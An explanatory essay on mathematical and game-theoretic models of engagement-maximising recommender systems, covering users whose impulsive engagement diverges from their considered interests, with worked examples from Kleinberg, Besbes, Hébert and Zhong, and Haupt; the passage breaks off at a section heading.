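# Modelling Engagement-Maximising Recommenders and Users Whose Engagement Misstates What They Want

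## What are the recommender and the user each trying to achieve?

A recommender system is an algorithm that chooses, from a very large set of videos, posts, songs, news articles or products, the few that a person sees next. YouTube's homepage, Facebook's feed and Spotify's suggestions all use one. Most of these systems favour items that a person is likely to respond to by clicking, liking or continuing to watch. Her responses may not reflect what she wants, and the less they do, the less well the system serves her. Computer scientists and economists have modelled this mismatch mathematically, treating the system and the user as two parties with different aims and different information.

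### How a feed picks the next item

Most companies keep their ranking code private, but the designs are much alike. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced the common design together from company blogs, papers by platform staff, journalism and leaked documents. They describe four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then uses a fast, rough method to cut the remaining items, possibly millions, to about 500 plausible ones. Ranking scores each candidate. Re-ranking adjusts the order, for instance to keep one account from filling the screen, and the top items go to the user.

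The ranking stage is the one that the models are about. For each candidate, a machine-learning model estimates the probability of every response the user might make, and the system takes a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Suppose a like has weight 1 and a share has weight 5. A clip with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.25. A clip with a 10% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a share scores 0.30, so the recommender shows it first. The weights reflect the platform's judgement about which responses matter, and engineers revise them. If a redesign makes the like button bigger, people press it more readily, so a like means less.

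The social network X (2026) has published a working example. The model behind its "For You" feed uses a user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict fifteen actions the user might take on each post. Blocking or muting the author and reporting the post carry negative weights. The system adds up the weighted predictions, lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly, and sorts the posts by score. No real platform optimises for engagement alone, as Thorburn and colleagues point out. Platforms commonly add terms that don't depend on the user's response, such as a penalty for probable spam.

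The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that the predictions are essentially based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Users count as similar chiefly because they have engaged with the same things. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching 20-second videos and skipping half of them, leaves more than half a million records. Each new response is added to the data used to train the next round of predictions. Platforms also mix in unfamiliar items, because repeating only what worked before would reveal nothing about a user's other interests.

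The system's guesses are often wrong. Users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The guesses are far more accurate in aggregate than for any one person on a given evening.

### Why engagement became the target

Engagement is the behaviour that a platform records and optimises, such as clicks, likes, comments, viewing time or session length. Some writers reserve the word for single actions and count time spent separately, but the models of impulsive users mostly measure engagement in time.

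A company may care about revenue, contented users and perhaps civic life, but an algorithm can't use these goals to choose the next video, because nobody can trace next year's revenue to a single recommendation. Engagement data arrives within seconds for every item on the screen, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats this as the main advantage of using engagement.

Engagement also tends to bring in money. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) explains that content platforms try to increase the time people spend on them because this creates room for more advertisements and for paid memberships. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which users who stay longer generate more data, the data improve the targeting of advertisements, and better targeting makes each further minute worth more. Companies also reward product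 teams for short-term gains in usage. *The Politics of Engagement in Platform Governance* (Lewis and Christin, 2024) traces how Facebook's early leaders combined the advertising industry's idea of emotional investment with an academic ideal of civic participation, so that engagement looked good for democracy as well as for business.

Cunningham (2023) argues in *Ranking by Engagement* that executives care most about long-run retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. On this account, teams optimise engagement mainly because they can measure it sooner. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the one that matters. A proxy can fail even by the company's own standards. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Clickbait thumbnails spread across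 the site, and the company switched to ranking by expected viewing time.

### What people do and what they want

The user cares about her utility, or true interest, which is how good the content is for her by whatever standard a model adopts, usually her own considered judgement. A platform has little or no direct data on utility, so designers infer it from clicks using the revealed-preference assumption that what people do shows what they want. Under this assumption, a man who watches six cookery videos in a row must like cookery videos.

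There is a decent case for the assumption. It spares the company from deciding what is good for other people, and Cunningham reports that engineers often reject attempts to judge quality because they consider them paternalistic. Asking users directly also has problems, because few people answer surveys and a stated preference (what users say they want or value when asked) may be an aspiration they never act on.

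*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how the assumption fails with a story about a party. A guest sits beside a bowl of crisps and, before he knows it, has eaten nearly all of them. The host notices, concludes that he loves crisps, and refills the bowl. He empties it again and goes home wishing he had eaten fewer. The host meant well and was right about how much he had eaten, but she wrongly inferred that he wanted more, and refilling the bowl made his evening worse.

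The same inference would probably have been fine for a bowl of salad. The host therefore has to know which foods people keep eating after they want to stop. Ignoring what guests eat, or banning crisps, wouldn't solve her problem. Online content is just as mixed. The most-viewed calculus tutorial may simply be the best one, as Kleinberg and colleagues remark, while a misleading headline can get many clicks without pleasing anyone.

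A guest who keeps eating crisps can be modelled as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to what is in front of it, so it takes the next crisp. System 2 is forward-looking and has some number of crisps in mind, possibly none. In a video feed, system 2 opens the app to learn how to fix a puncture, and system 1 keeps letting the next clip play. The models take only the systems' names from psychology. A person has inconsistent preferences when her impulsive behaviour departs from her considered interests in this way. Kleinberg and colleagues build a formal model of session length on the division between the two systems.

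The models also treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. This is a substantive choice, because someone could reasonably object that a user also wanted her evening of silly clips, and that her more earnest preferences have no special authority over that one. Judging whether a user is worse off requires some standard of utility, and the models usually use this one.

Engagement contains some information about utility, but some actions are better evidence of a user's considered interests than others. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) places signals on a range from impulsive, such as resharing a link without opening it, to deliberative, such as writing a long comment or changing a setting. Even deliberative signals can mislead, since people write long comments when they are furious.

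### The interaction as a game

In mathematics, a game describes a situation in which each party's result depends on what the others do. It specifies the players, their actions, their payoffs, the information each has when acting, and the order of moves. In a video feed, the players are the viewer and the algorithm. The viewer chooses whether to watch or skip, and the algorithm chooses the next video. A payoff is the quantity a player's choices are meant to maximise, which might be utility for the viewer and minutes watched for the algorithm. The viewer knows why she opened the app, while the algorithm has only the record of what she watched and skipped. A strategy is a player's complete rule for what to do in each situation. In an equilibrium, no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

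In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds as well as it can. The leader has an advantage because she can anticipate the response when she chooses. A viewer who skips every gossip clip until the algorithm stops offering them is acting as a leader. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, makes users the leaders, on the ground that a platform sees their habits over many interactions and fits its recommendations to them. Modellers who make the platform the leader judge instead that it fixes a ranking rule and viewers adjust their habits to it.

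The algorithm's main difficulty is that it does not know the user's type. A type is a label for a user's interests in a session, such as "here for a repair lesson" or "here to unwind", so the same person on the same account can have different types in different sessions. Shirali gives the example of a listener who wants calm music while she works but in the evening wants a singer she likes, whose songs distract her when she is working.

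The algorithm starts the session with a prior belief, which is a probability for each type of user, and updates it to a posterior belief based on the user's behaviour. Suppose 30% of the people who open a video app at noon want repair lessons and 70% want comedy. Lesson-seekers skip a comedy clip 80% of the time, and comedy fans skip one 20% of the time. The app shows a comedy clip and the viewer skips it. Lesson-seekers who skip make up 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of all viewers, and comedy fans who skip make up 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The posterior probability that this viewer wants a lesson is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. If the viewer skips a second comedy clip, it rises to about 87%.

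The skip is informative only because the two types skip at different rates. If comedy fans skipped as often as the other type, the posterior would stay at 30% however often she skipped. So how much a viewer can reveal to the algorithm by skipping depends partly on how other viewers behave.

By skipping, she may also give up a fairly amusing clip for a benefit that comes only later, in better recommendations. Whether skipping seems worthwhile to her depends on how much weight she gives to future videos. Modellers represent this with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step she has to wait. With γ = 0.5, the next video counts for half as much as the current one and the video after that for a quarter. The weights add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This total is her effective horizon, roughly the number of future interactions she takes into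 account. It is 2 videos when γ is 0.5, 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

A myopic user responds only to the item in front of her. A strategic user also considers how her response will change later recommendations, and may skip a clip she would have enjoyed so that tomorrow's feed is better. The question in Shirali's game is how long her horizon must be for skipping the clip to benefit her.

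### A selfish platform and a mistaken one

Two quite different platforms can end up running the same feed, which makes them easy to confuse.

In Shirali's model, the recommendation algorithm's payoff is engagement itself, which the platform might turn into advertising revenue. The model assumes that the algorithm has information about how each type of user behaves and lacks only information about which type is present. Evidence that a viewer regretted her evening would not change the algorithm's recommendations, because regret is not part of its payoff.

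Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the second platform, like the host at the party, wants its users to be as well off as possible, but observes how long they stay and not how much good the session did them. Under the revealed-preference assumption, it treats the longest session as the best and selects content to maximise session length. Removing the profit motive would not help, which the researchers illustrate with an imagined browser plug-in that re-ranks a feed purely for the user's benefit. If the plug-in had only her activity to guide it, it would also promote whatever she engages with most.

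A mistaken platform needs better information, and a good enough survey could change what it shows. A selfish platform would need a different incentive, which could come from regulation, from customers leaving, or from users who withhold their attention until showing the tempting clips no longer benefits the platform.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that companies have good intentions, though they do not claim that real companies do. They make this assumption because regulators need an accurate account of user behaviour to say which practices cause harm, even where profit explains much of that harm. Real companies probably fall somewhere between benevolence and pure profit-seeking. If Cunningham is right that executives prize retention, a company has a selfish reason to care whether people regret the time they spend, but only to the extent that regret stops them coming back.

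## Why can a longer session leave a user worse off?

Kleinberg and colleagues modelled one user in one session to work out when a well-meaning platform makes its users worse off by maximising session length. The user sees items such as videos or posts one after another, and after each she either goes on to the next or leaves. Four quantities describe her situation.

The value v is the average benefit that system 2, her forward-looking side, gets from an item while it is still interested. The outside option W is what she would have gained in the same time by doing something else, such as sleeping, so an item system 2 wants has a net value of v − W to her. The span q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants another. With probability 1 − q it loses interest, and later items give it no benefit. The moreishness p (from "moreish", a British word for food that is hard to stop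 eating) is the probability that an item makes system 1, her impulsive side, go straight on to the next one. When that happens, system 2 cannot stop her. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether she stays.

### The two phases of a session

In the first phase, the user's system 2 is still interested. Her prospects are the same after every item, so if the session was worth starting, it is worth continuing. She takes the first wanted item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of wanted items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), and each adds v − W to her utility.

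The second phase begins when system 2 has had enough. She would now like to leave, but she can do so only after an item that fails to hook system 1. She sits through one unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which comes to p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average. Each costs her W, because she gives up the time and gets nothing for it. Adding the two phases together gives:

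expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that system 1 may take over. If the user's expected utility would be negative, she stays away, and both quantities are zero. She doesn't need to know p, q and v to make this decision, as long as she knows how her visits tend to turn out. Shirali's game between users and an algorithm includes this model of session length as a special case.

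The formula counts only the time the user loses to an unwanted item and omits any further harm, such as a clip leaving her anxious or misinformed.

Suppose that W = 1 and v = 3. The table compares four feeds.

| Feed | p | q | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 0 |
| Longer span | 0 | 2/3 | 3 | 6 |

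The first three feeds differ only in moreishness, p. As p rises from 0 to 0.8, the session grows from two items to six. The user doesn't want any of the four extra items, and together they cancel what she gained from the first two. Above 0.8, visiting would leave her worse off, so she quits.

The last feed holds her interest for longer. Her session grows from the original two items to three, as it did when p rose to 0.5, but her utility rises by 2 instead of falling by 1. A platform that tested both changes would see the same 50% increase in average session length.

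More detailed statistics on session length wouldn't be enough to determine how much the user benefits. The length formula can be rewritten as 1/(1 − q) + 1/(1 − p) − 1, and swapping p and q changes neither this average nor the full distribution of session lengths. A feed with q = 2/3 and p = 0 gives the user a utility of 6, while a feed with q = 0 and p = 2/3 produces the same distribution and gives her a utility of 0. The value v doesn't appear in the length formula, so if the platform made every item twice as good, its existing visitors would stay only as long as before.

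Lawmakers face a version of this problem when they try to regulate addictive design. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out in *Digital addiction* that some features increase the time people spend because they are entertaining, and people would choose more of them in advance, while others do so by making self-control harder. The economists call for more research on how to tell the two apart.

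### What the available content allows

A platform cannot set p, q and v directly. It selects content by features it can observe, such as topic, and each selection brings some combination of the three. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "content manifold" for the set of combinations that the available content allows. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and this one lies in a space whose axes are p, q and v. When engineers test a new ranking rule, they move to another point on the manifold without knowing its p, q and v values.

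The first three feeds in the table lie on a very simple manifold, where only moreishness varies. By Proposition 3.1 in the paper, the content that maximises engagement on such a manifold gives the user a utility of exactly zero. As long as she keeps visiting, raising moreishness always lengthens her session, so the platform raises it until any more would drive her away. The limit is p = 1 − W/((v − W)/(1 − q) + W), or 0.8 in the example. As moreishness increased, the platform's staff would see engagement climb steadily, then fall to nothing past this limit as she went "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with people who publicly announce that they are deleting their accounts, often among the heaviest users. They offer this as a familiar pattern and don't measure how common it is.

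Moreishness can also bring benefits, since a clip that hooks system 1 may please system 2 too. Suppose v = 3 + 2p, so that more moreish items are also more valuable, with W and q as before. The user's utility is 4 when p = 0 and peaks at 5 when p = 0.5, in a session of three items. Beyond that point her utility falls, because the loss from extra unwanted items exceeds the gain from better content. At p ≈ 0.88 her session lasts about 9.5 items and her utility is zero.

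Proposition 3.2 covers the general case, in which value rises by k for each unit of moreishness. Utility peaks at p = 1 − √(W(1 − q)/k) if k is greater than W(1 − q), and engagement again peaks where utility reaches zero. With k above that threshold, a platform on this manifold that pursued engagement would first help its users and then harm them, while session length rose throughout. If k is smaller, the better content never makes up for the lost time, and the user does best with no moreishness.

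Most feeds mix several kinds of content. According to Proposition 3.3, if a feed draws each item at random from several sources, its p, q and v are weighted averages of the sources' p, q and v. Some design features can therefore be represented as content. A reminder to take a break is like an item with low moreishness, low value and a long span. Its span is long because it does nothing to satisfy the interest that brought the user to the app.

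Replacing one item in ten in the table's very moreish feed with a reminder (p = 0, v = 0, q = 1) changes the averages to p = 0.72, v = 2.7 and q = 0.55. The user's session shrinks from 6 items to about 4.8, and her utility rises from 0 to about 1.2. In the feed with no moreishness, the same reminders lengthen her session slightly, from 2 items to 2.2, and lower her utility from 4 to about 3.8. Whether reminders help therefore depends on the content around them.

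Autoplay should have the opposite effect to a reminder, raising p because system 2 gets fewer chances to step in. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), 38 of 76 American Netflix users turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days and the rest left it on. Turning it off made sessions 17 minutes shorter on average and cut viewing by 21 minutes a day. The time between sessions did not change.

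Lower moreishness would produce this pattern in people who were already willing to visit, but the pattern doesn't show that they didn't want the 17 minutes, since having to press a button could also end a session that a viewer was mildly happy to continue. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay's effects outweighed its convenience, and the study excluded people who had already turned autoplay off, who may have been the ones it bothered most. Comparing types of content might reveal more. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if autoplay increased viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the platform could reasonably infer that gossip was more moreish.

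Some platforms offer a menu of items and let the user choose the next one. In an extension of the model, she scans the thumbnails in random order and picks the first one that appeals to system 1. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of appealing to system 1, a menu of ten has a 65% chance of containing at least one that does. A longer menu therefore gives system 2 better options but fewer opportunities to choose among them. The menu that maximises engagement tends to be longer than the one that is best for the user. It can also be shorter, because a user who knows that a long menu may trap her becomes more selective about staying.

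### When engagement is good enough

On some manifolds, the most engaging content is also the best for the user. When it isn't, Theorem 4.1 shows that it either is more moreish than the best content, or has a longer span and a lower value, or both.

Suppose the most engaging content is no more moreish than the best content. Its sessions are longer, so the extra length must come from a longer span. A longer span would normally raise utility, and the user wastes no more time in the second phase than she would with the best content. Her utility can therefore be lower only if each item is worth less to her.

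The second possibility does not require the user to be impulsive. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate it with someone looking for a tutorial. Suppose one clear video would answer her question and be worth 6 to her. With W = 1, she watches one item and gains 5. If the platform instead offers confusing videos worth 2 each, and she needs four of them on average, her engagement quadruples but she gains only 4.

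Theorem 4.2 gives conditions under which maximising engagement does little harm. Suppose that no available content has moreishness above α, and that the value of all of it lies within β of some figure v₀. Then the most engaging content gives the user at most this much less utility than the best content:

2β × (expected length of the best session) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.1, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and a best session of two items, the shortfall is at most about 0.74, out of a best possible utility of around 4. Raising α to 0.5 raises the bound to 3.5, which is too large to guarantee much. The bound's first term grows with the length of the session because small losses on each item add up.

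The theorem holds because, under its conditions, only a longer span can lengthen a session by much, and a longer span is good for the user. The conditions don't limit how much span can vary. A library of equally good lectures might meet them, but a feed that mixes lectures with gossip probably would not. Platforms can't check the conditions from engagement data, because the conditions concern p and v, which platforms don't observe.

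### How well the assumptions hold

In the basic model, each item is drawn independently from the same pool. Real platforms often choose the next item to match the last one, which can lengthen sessions. In *WatchLens* (Kim and Lee, 2026), 30 university students used an experimental short-video site for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. Beside each video, the site suggested either more from the same category or a mixture from all five categories, and every student spent two days with each version. Same-category suggestions raised the median viewing time per session from 700 seconds to 1,079.

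The pool of 1,000 videos was the same in both versions, so the averages for the pool can't explain the difference. Students may have found a category they liked and stayed in it, so the longer sessions could have been better. The number of videos per session rose only from 23 to 25, but the time students spent watching each video rose more, from 34 seconds to 44.8. A model that measures engagement by counting items would not capture this increase in viewing time.

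The fixed probabilities also mean that a session in the model never becomes less likely to end as it goes on, which researchers can check against real sessions. If p and q are both 0.5, the chance of leaving is 25% after the first item and 33% after the second, and keeps climbing towards 50%. Vasiloudis, Vahabi and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Session Length in Media Streaming*, studied four million sessions at a music service and fitted a separate curve to each listener's sessions. For 44% of listeners, a session became less likely to end the longer it lasted.

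Vasiloudis and colleagues acknowledge that sampling noise may account for some of this. It could also arise if a person's purposes vary from day to day. A listener who sometimes wants a single song and sometimes wants music for a whole working day will have both short and long sessions, and a session that has already lasted an hour is probably one of the long ones. The model could still describe each session, but a platform that estimated one p and one q per person would misjudge most of this listener's visits.

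Kleinberg and colleagues also give a version in which interest fades gradually, with each item worth a fixed fraction of the one before. The user then plans a stopping point and leaves at her first opportunity after it. As moreishness rises, she moves the stopping point earlier, because every further item risks starting a run that she can't stop. Suppose W = 1, the first item is worth 3 and each later item is worth half as much as the last. Her expected session grows from 2 items at p = 0 to 3 at p = 0.5, and drops back to 2 just above that. It then climbs to 5 at p = 0.8, beyond which she quits. Her utility falls smoothly throughout, from 2.5 at p = 0 to 2 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0.8. Engagement is therefore an even less reliable guide to her utility in this version, although the abrupt exit at high moreishness remains.

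The prediction of zero utility at the engagement peak depends on users foreseeing their own lapses. An experiment in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) suggests that people do this fairly well. The researchers asked roughly 2,000 American adults to predict their future use of social media, web browsers and YouTube, then recorded their actual use. People in the control group used these apps for 6.1 minutes a day more than they had predicted, an error of about 4%. The researchers had reminded them of their recent use before asking, so unaided predictions might be worse.

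In the model, underestimating session length by 4% makes little difference. In the original example, a user who does this keeps visiting until her sessions last 6.25 items, when she loses 0.25 per visit. Larger errors do more harm because the number of unwanted items rises steeply when p is high. A user who believes that p is 0.8 when it is 0.9 expects to break even but loses 5. She also keeps coming back, so the platform gets no signal that anything is wrong until she learns from experience.

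The same experiment is evidence against fixed tastes. Some participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than people who had not been offered the money, apparently because using less had weakened the habit. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habits out of their model. They distinguish moreishness from addiction because in addiction, past consumption changes what a person wants later. If habits build up over weeks, a short test of a more moreish feed will understate how much it eventually increases use.

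The model also treats the outside option as given, but a platform can make life without it worse, and users may keep visiting for that reason. Allcott and colleagues note that people who would prefer to use social media less may stay because they would miss out on what others are doing there. In the model, this corresponds to a lower W. If W falls from 1 to 0.5 in the original example, the user tolerates moreishness of up to 0.91 instead of 0.8, and her longest session doubles from 6 items to 12.

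Besides session length, real platforms know how many people visit and how often. These figures can help because people have different outside options and so don't all quit at the same point. Suppose W is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 across users. When p rises from 0.8 to 0.85, about 43% of users leave. The remaining users' sessions are 28% longer, but total viewing across the original group falls by 28%. A team that looked only at average session length would consider the change a success, while executives who cared about retention, as Cunningham believes most do, would consider it a serious failure. Satisfaction surveys could reveal a problem sooner, because nobody in this example leaves until p passes 0.8, and by then every user is already worse off than at p = 0.

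## Does engagement mislead even when users have no self-control problem?

Engagement can diverge from utility even when users aren't impulsive. The user looking for a tutorial in the previous section could stop whenever she liked, but she was still worse off when the platform gave her four confusing videos instead of one clear one. Several models assume users like her, who know what they enjoy and leave when they want to. Engagement still misleads in these models, either because a click carries very little information or because a platform profits by slowly giving users the information they came for. Even a platform that aims only to maximise utility can serve people badly if some tastes and some kinds of content are harder to learn about than others.

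### A click hides how much the user gained

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a user who visits a platform repeatedly. On each visit the platform offers two items, and she picks one or neither. Popular items have the same positive average value V for everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p on average to a small share p of users and −1 to everyone else, so their average value across all users is zero. Picking neither, the outside option, also has an average value of zero. A random term reflecting her mood and the particular item is added to each option's average value for her, and she picks the option with the highest total.

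She knows how much she would enjoy each option, while the platform sees only which one she took. Besbes and colleagues use a standard distribution for the random term, which gives short formulas for an offer of two items with average values a and b:

chance of picking an item = (eᵃ + eᵇ)/(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

expected utility = ln(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

Suppose V = 1 and one user in ten is a niche fan, so a niche item is worth 9 to fans and −1 to the rest.

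| Items offered | User | Chance of picking an item | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | Anyone | 84.5% | 1.86 |
| One of each | Majority | 75.5% | 1.41 |
| One of each | Niche fan | 99.99% | 9.00 |

Adding a niche item to the offer raises a fan's utility almost fivefold. Her chance of picking something rises by only about 15 percentage points, because she was already picking something on most visits and the chance can't exceed 100%. A platform that counts clicks therefore misses most of what she gained.

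The platform also doesn't know who the fans are. To find them it has to show niche items to everybody, which makes nine users in ten less likely to pick anything. On a first visit, the mixed offer lowers average engagement from 84.5% to 78.0% and raises average utility from 1.86 to 2.17. An engagement-maximising platform will accept the drop only if the fans it finds click enough extra times later to make up for it. With V = 1, the formulas imply that they can't if the platform's effective horizon is shorter than about 0.575 × (1 − p)/p visits. That threshold is about 5 visits when one user in ten is a fan and about 114 when one in 200 is. In the first case, a patient platform might well look for fans just to get their clicks.

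Theorem 1 in the paper gives the general result that, however patient the platform is, if fans are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing anyone a niche item. In the model, the platform knows what share of users are fans, but under this policy it never learns which users they are.

Besbes and colleagues propose a different policy. The platform starts by offering one item of each type and updates its estimate of the chance that the user is a fan. It continues with mixed offers as long as this estimate is at least p, and otherwise switches to two popular items. In the example, 91% of majority users pass over the niche item on their first visit, which is enough for the platform to switch. Exploring this way loses few picks because the popular item stays on the screen. If the platform offered two niche items instead, majority users would pick something only 42% of the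 time.

When V = 1 and fans are very rare, this policy reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises users' utility by 53.4%, compared with always showing popular items, if the platform has a discount factor of 0.99. If the platform counts only the current visit, engagement falls by 10.6% and utility rises by 29.3%. The difference arises because exploration reduces engagement in the first visit or two, while fans benefit on every later visit.

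The 53% figure depends heavily on how the model scales value. Each fan gains proportionately more as fans become rarer, so when one user in 200 is a fan, a niche item is worth 199 to that fan and a popular item is worth 1. The average gain stays close to 1 per visit however few people receive it, and everyone else does slightly worse on their first visits. Anyone who doubts that a few people gain so much, or that their gains can be added to other people's losses, has reason to discount the figure. But the policy also did well in less rigid simulations, where Besbes and colleagues drew niche values from a range of continuous distributions and tested a platform that knew none of the values. The platform made mixed offers for a fixed trial period, then showed whichever type the user had picked more often. When few users valued niche items highly, a patient platform gave up very little engagement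 and greatly improved utility.

The loss would disappear if the platform could record how strongly a user preferred her choice and optimise for that. Viewing time is more informative than a click, but it can't exceed the length of the video, and more minutes can mean less value, as with the confusing tutorials.

### Keeping a rational user waiting

Even if a platform knew the user better, she wouldn't necessarily benefit. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2026) assumes that the platform profits from the user's attention, knows her preferences perfectly and has complete control over the information she receives. The user is fully rational, knows how informative the platform's content tends to be, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and can leave at any time.

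Suppose she has to decide whether to repair her boiler or replace it. The right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1, she starts out at 50:50, and each hour of delay costs her 2. She can process only a limited amount of information per hour. The model measures information as a reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50:50 and zero when she is certain. If c is her confidence in the better option when she stops, her entropy is h(c) = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c), and it starts at ln 2. With a capacity of one unit per hour, reaching confidence c takes ln 2 − h(c) hours on average. Her expected gain is therefore:

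net gain = (2c − 1) − 2 × (ln 2 − h(c))

The first term is what she expects from the decision, and the second is what she loses by waiting. If she could choose her own information, she would stop at 73% confidence after about 7 minutes, with a net gain of 0.24.

The platform would like her to stay longer. An earlier version of the paper, Hébert and Zhong (2022), works through what happens if useful items become rarer and more reliable. When a useful item leaves her 92% confident, she waits about 24 minutes on average and her net gain falls to 0.02. This is still better than leaving, so she stays. The platform can push her confidence to about 92.4% and her wait to 25 minutes, where her net gain is zero. If it went any further, she would not open the app. She makes a much better decision about her boiler, but the time it took cancels the benefit, so she is no better off than if she had tossed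 a coin.

She would leave if she reached 73% confidence, because more information would no longer be worth the time. The platform therefore avoids informing her gradually. It shows her a stream of content that leaves her at 50:50, until a single decisive item takes her straight to 92.4%. Hébert and Zhong call this strategy "dilution". The decisive item arrives at random at a constant rate, so after 20 minutes without it she still expects to wait another 25 minutes. Her position is the same as when she started, so if starting was worthwhile, continuing is too. The platform doesn't have to commit to the plan in advance, because it has no reason to change course while she waits.

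The general proof combines two constraints. She will take part only if the expected benefit of a better decision covers the cost of her time, and the time she spends can't be less than the information she absorbs divided by her capacity. Together these give:

(cost of delay ÷ capacity) × information absorbed ≤ benefit of a better decision

A platform that profits from the information a user absorbs keeps increasing that information until the benefit to her equals the value of the time she spends, which leaves her with no net gain. The proof assumes that the platform can't get everything it wants before reaching this limit. In the boiler example, complete certainty would take time worth 1.39 to her and bring a benefit of 1, so the platform reaches the limit before she is completely certain.

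Her beliefs become extreme for the same reason. Her capacity is fixed, so she absorbs more information when she attends for longer, and her beliefs move further from where they began. "Extreme" here means confident, and her confidence is justified because she is right 92.4% of the time. Hébert and Zhong loosely compare the result to the "rabbit holes" that recommendation algorithms are accused of creating. But the content in their model is never false or slanted, so the model can't explain how people become confident in false beliefs.

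The outcome changes if the platform earns money only from content unrelated to her decision, such as advertisements she clicks on. Under the same measure of information, she then receives exactly the useful information she would have chosen, mixed with enough advertising to cancel her gain, so she again ends up no better off. In the boiler example, she would spend roughly 7 minutes on information and 7 on advertising, and leave 73% confident. Her feed would be broad and noisy, unlike the narrow, deep feed from the first platform.

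The two-self model in the previous section also predicted zero utility at the engagement peak, so heavy use with little benefit isn't enough to show that people lack self-control. Reminders to take a break wouldn't help the woman with the boiler, because she already stops exactly when she should.

Whether the platform charges money or profits from her attention matters more. If it charged money, it would supply the information she valued most, because she would pay the most for it. The result also depends on the platform being able to change her beliefs all at once. The 2022 version shows that if her beliefs could move only gradually, and there were only two possibilities to distinguish, the platform could do no better than to give her the information she would have chosen herself. The result also makes the strong assumption that the platform knows her preferences perfectly. Real platforms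 usually guess wrong about what a user will respond to, and a platform unsure of her patience would have to leave her some benefit or risk losing her.

### When the platform misreads its users

A platform that cared only about utility would still have to work out what each person likes. In *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, Haupt (2025) studies a benevolent algorithm that gets a noisy reading of each user's type and shows her the content she is most likely to prefer. Each user belongs to a majority or a minority, knows her own taste, and gains 1 from content that matches it and 0 from content that doesn't.

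Suppose, as in the first section, that 30% of users want repair lessons and 70% want comedy. The algorithm's reading averages 0 for lesson-seekers and 1 for comedy fans, with bell-shaped errors around each average. If the groups were the same size, the algorithm would put its cutoff at 0.5, halfway between the two averages. But there are more comedy fans, so a reading of 0.5 probably comes from one of them, and the algorithm sets the cutoff below 0.5.

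When the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the best cutoff is about 0.29. Lesson-seekers get lessons 72% of the time, comedy fans get comedy 92% of the time, and lessons make up 27% of recommendations. If the standard deviation doubles to 1, lesson-seekers get lessons only 36% of the time and the share of lessons falls to 17%, while comedy fans still get comedy 91% of the time. Haupt proves that with errors of this kind, the minority's utility falls as the noise grows. This happens because the algorithm treats a user whose type is unclear as part of the majority, which is correct more often.

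Haupt also states a theorem that the share of minority content never exceeds the minority's share of the population under any symmetric noise, meaning noise that distorts readings of the two types in mirror-image ways. This is too broad. In the first section's example, lesson-seekers skipped a comedy clip 80% of the time and comedy fans skipped it 20% of the time, which is symmetric. An algorithm that offers a lesson to everyone who skips recommends lessons to 38% of users, although only 30% want them, and it serves each group correctly 80% of the time. A skip is a yes-or-no signal, so the algorithm has no cutoff to move gradually towards the minority, as it had with the bell-shaped readings.

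With asymmetric noise, the share of minority content can be anything from zero to twice the minority's size. It is zero when the algorithm's reading of users' tastes is pure noise, because it then shows everyone comedy. It is twice the minority's size when the algorithm recognises every lesson-seeker but mistakes an equal number of comedy fans for them. Lessons then make up 60% of recommendations, and lesson-seekers always get lessons, while comedy fans get comedy only 57% of the time. So a minority can do better than the majority if its tastes are easier to detect.

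Either accurate readings or a second slot on the screen would remove the loss. With a second slot, the algorithm could offer a lesson and a comedy clip and let each user choose, much like the mixed offers of Besbes and colleagues. Haupt takes the noise as given, although people in a minority may change their behaviour so that the algorithm recognises them.

### When some content draws more reactions

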